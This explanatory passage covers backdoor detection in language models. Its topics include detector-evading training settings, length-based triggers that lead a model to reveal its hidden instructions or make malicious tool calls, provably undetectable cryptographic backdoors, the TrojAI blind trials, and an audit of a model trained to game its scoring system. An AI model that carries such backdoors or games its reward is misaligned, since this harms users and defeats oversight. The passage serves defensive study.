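An attacker may be able to produce an unfamiliar kind of backdoor just by changing the training settings. In *Rethinking Backdoor Detection Evaluation for Language Models*, Yan, Mo and colleagues (2024) planted backdoors in RoBERTa-base, a small language model, while training it to judge the sentiment of film reviews or to recognise hate speech. The trigger was a rare word, a sentence or an unusual sentence structure. In ordinary training, they poisoned 3% of the examples and stopped once the attack success rate reached 70%. For gentle training, they poisoned 0.5% and halved the learning rate, which controls how far each step moves the weights. For harsh training, they kept the 3% but multiplied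 the learning rate by five and trained for 200 passes over the data.

They then tried three detectors. PICCOLO and DBS use gradients to reconstruct a possible trigger, and the third is a classifier trained on weight statistics from 100 clean and poisoned models. On an existing benchmark of 140 models, PICCOLO had caught 81% of the backdoored ones and the other two had each caught 69%. In the new experiments, gentle and harsh training each made backdoors harder to detect in 12 of 18 combinations of dataset, trigger and detector. In one comparison on the hate-speech data, the weight classifier's detection rate fell from 100% to zero. Accuracy on clean inputs stayed between 91% and 95% throughout, so an ordinary test would not have revealed the change.

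Gentle and harsh training defeat detectors in different ways. Gentle training stops as soon as the backdoor works, so even the correct trigger has a weak effect and a search may miss it. Harsh training makes the model respond only to the exact trigger, so near misses give a gradient search no signal to follow. It also moves the weights far from those of the models the weight classifier was trained on. PICCOLO did worse against gentle training, while the other two detectors did worse against harsh training.

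Yan and colleagues studied one small model and two classification tasks, so their percentages don't carry over to chatbots. They suggest including models trained at different intensities when building a detector. Microsoft tested its scanner on heavily trained backdoors, so it may also do worse on those planted with lighter training.

### Triggers outside the wording

Many detectors also assume that the trigger is a piece of text. Bullwinkel and colleagues focused on fixed triggers and left out those that vary or depend on context. *MetaBackdoor* (Wen, Russinovich and colleagues, 2026) used the length of the input as the trigger. A language model must encode each token's position to process words in order, so its internal activity also carries information about length. Training can link that information to a target behaviour, so the trigger doesn't require any suspicious words.

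In one demonstration, the model disclosed its confidential standing instructions once the input met a length condition. In another, an ordinary conversation grew to the trigger length, and the model then made a malicious tool call without the attacker having to send anything. Wen and colleagues also combined length with a trigger in the text, which makes the condition narrower and harder to find.

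A list of candidate words can't include a trigger of this kind. Checks that replace or hide one word at a time may not disable it either, because they hardly change the length. If the appliance company tests its chatbot with thousands of short, single questions and the trigger is a conversation of more than 8,000 tokens, no test contains the trigger.

The paired test still works if the tester varies the length of the conversation. The company could ask the same question about the heater at the start of a conversation and again after 10, 50 and 200 harmless messages. It would need a clean model as a control, since ordinary models also make more mistakes in long conversations. After release, it could add conversation length to the slices it monitors.

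Triggers can also depend on meaning, so a clean result covers only the concepts that somebody tried. The experiments with topics and multi-agent settings showed that a tester who thinks of the right concept can detect these triggers. Reese and colleagues conclude that abstract concepts and conversational context make traditional detection methods for large language models obsolete and computationally infeasible, which is too pessimistic for such a tester.

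### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

Better testing provably doesn't help against some backdoors. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim, Vaikuntanathan and Zamir proved two main results, which differ in what the tester is allowed to see.

The first applies to any classifier when the tester has only black-box access. It assumes that one-way functions exist, meaning functions that are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. Nobody has proved this, but much of modern cryptography relies on it. The attacker adds a checker for digital signatures, which are codes that anyone can verify but only the holder of a secret key can produce. If a bank buys such a classifier to approve loans, the attacker can make tiny changes to an application, for example in the last digits of the amount, so that it contains a valid signature. The checker detects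 the signature and the classifier approves the loan.

Without the key, no efficient tester can find even one input on which the altered classifier and the original disagree. If a signature has 128 bits and only one value is valid for each application, the earlier formula for random testing gives 3 × 2^128, or about 10^39 tests. White-box access doesn't help the tester find such an input, but it may reveal that the model contains a signature checker, which the construction does not hide.

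In the second result, the tester has white-box access, including the weights, the training data and the random numbers used in training, and still can't tell whether the model has a backdoor. The result applies to random Fourier features, a method that trains only the last layer of a small network and leaves the first layer's weights random. The attacker replaces those random weights with numbers that look random but contain a hidden pattern. Adding a secret key to an input then reverses the classifier's answer. Detecting the pattern would require solving problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions, that cryptographers believe are infeasible. The researchers give a similar construction for another simple network, based on a different hard problem.

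In terms of error rates, the white-box theorem means that for every efficient test:

P(alarm | backdoored) − P(alarm | clean) ≈ 0

Such a test flags backdoored and clean models equally often, so neither an alarm nor a clean result changes the odds.

The theorem proves that these backdoors can exist, but not that every practical backdoor is one of them. Its white-box version covers networks with one hidden layer, whereas a language model has many layers and developers train all of them. Goldwasser and colleagues call the result a proof of concept and leave open whether the hidden pattern could survive further training. They also think backdoors planted by data poisoning probably wouldn't meet this strict definition of undetectable, because of methods such as spectral signatures.

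Their results also suggest defences that don't require detection. A customer can supply the random numbers and demand cryptographic proof that the trainer used them. Adding random noise to each input and averaging the answers can disable a backdoor that relies on tiny changes, as long as the noise is larger than those changes, but too much noise would make the classifier useless.

In a later reply, *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, Kaneko (2026) considers an attacker who can influence the model only through the labels on training examples, which mark some inputs as triggers and others as normal. If training on m such examples produces a model that follows the trigger rule, then training is itself an efficient way to learn the rule from m examples. A defender with the same number of labelled examples can learn it by running the same procedure. Poisoning therefore can't teach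 the model a rule that is too hard for any defender to learn.

Kaneko tested this on four chat models with seven to nine billion weights each. When the trigger rule depended on one secret position in the input, the attack success rate and the defender's success at reconstructing the rule rose together. When the rule came from a hard cryptographic problem, both stayed at chance.

This result offers a tester limited reassurance, because the defender needs correctly labelled, representative inputs with and without the trigger, which someone scanning an unfamiliar model lacks. Kaneko also distinguishes reconstructing a trigger rule from detecting that a backdoor exists, and proves nothing about detection. The argument doesn't cover edited weights or tampered random numbers. Kaneko reports that Draguns and colleagues (2024) wrote a hard-to-recover trigger rule directly into a model's weights.

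### Nineteen thousand test models

TrojAI, a programme of the US intelligence agency IARPA that started in 2020, ran the largest blind trials of backdoor detectors. Its test team, led by NIST, built 19,264 models, about half of them with backdoors. The models ranged from small malware-detection networks to language models with nine billion weights. Research teams submitted their detectors as sealed software packages, which NIST ran offline on models the teams had never seen.

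Testing on secret models exposed weaknesses that public tests would have missed. One team's early detectors did very well on the public training models but poorly on the secret ones. Several detectors designed for one round of image classifiers also did badly on classifiers from other rounds.

TrojAI scored detectors partly by AUC, the probability that a detector ranks a randomly chosen backdoored model above a randomly chosen clean one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. Published scores for methods that reconstruct triggers ranged from 0.61 to 1.00 across 17 rounds. In one round of image classifiers, three teams scored 0.93, 0.90 and 0.61. Since AUC doesn't depend on how common backdoors are, a detector with a high score could still produce as many false alarms as the one in the repository example.

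In one round with language models, four detectors scored a perfect 1.00 on 12 secret models. If six of the 12 had backdoors, a detector that guessed would do this only once in 924 tries, so luck probably doesn't explain the scores. But the organisers had admitted only backdoors with attack success rates above 95%. When they ran the same four detectors on weaker backdoors, the scores varied widely and the worst was close to guessing. Weaker backdoors aren't always much harder to detect, though. In an earlier round with question-answering models, they lowered the median score by less than 0.05.

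A detail of how the attacker planted the backdoor could matter more than the backdoor's strength. In another experiment, the organisers trained probes to recognise when a backdoor was active in a language model. The probes' average AUC was 0.998 when the target phrase had come directly after the trigger in the poisoned examples, and 0.865 when it could come anywhere later.

False alarms remained a problem throughout the programme, as detectors often reacted to ordinary classification errors or to natural triggers that nobody had planted. To reduce this confusion, the organisers made the test models as accurate as they could and set aside many that fell short. This made it clearer what a detector was responding to, but it probably also made the trials easier than scanning a public repository, where many clean models are badly trained.

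### Testing the detector first

A company can run a smaller trial of its own before relying on a detector. One group plants harmless backdoors in models like those the company uses, such as a trigger that makes the chatbot mention an imaginary brand of kettle. A second group runs the detector without knowing which models have backdoors, or how many. It records every verdict before the first group reveals the answers. If the second group adjusts the detector after seeing the answers, the next trial requires new models.

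Some of the clean models should have the same fine-tuning as the backdoored ones, because otherwise the detector may learn to recognise fine-tuning instead of backdoors. Some should have ordinary faults, such as mislabelled examples, an outdated manual or an accidental link between caravans and extension leads. A detector that flags these may still be useful for finding faulty models, but its alarms are not evidence of an attack.

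The backdoors should differ in trigger, training intensity and attack success rate, and the company should report misses separately for each type. Suppose a detector misses 4% of backdoors triggered by a fixed string, 30% of those triggered by a topic and 90% of those triggered by length. In a trial with 50 models of each type, its overall detection rate would be 59%. With 130 fixed-string models and ten of each other type, the rate would be 89%. The company should also report separate false alarm rates for clean models that are sound and clean models that are faulty.

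These figures are also less certain when the detector was tested on a small number of backdoors of each type. If it misses none of 50 backdoors of one type, its true miss rate for that type could still be almost 6%.

Blind trials can test human auditors as well. *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, published by Anthropic in March 2025, describes one. Researchers had trained a model to exploit flaws in the system that scored its answers. It would add chocolate to recipes where it didn't belong, for example, because it had learned that the scoring system favoured this. Four teams then looked for anything concerning without knowing how the researchers had trained the model. Three found the hidden objective, using methods that included probing conversations, analysis of internal activity and searches of the training data. The fourth, which had no access to the model's weights or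 training data, did not.

The objective affected ordinary answers, so the teams didn't have to find a rare trigger first. The trial also used only one model, which had a hidden objective. Giving the teams a clean model under the same conditions would have tested whether they reported hidden objectives that didn't exist.
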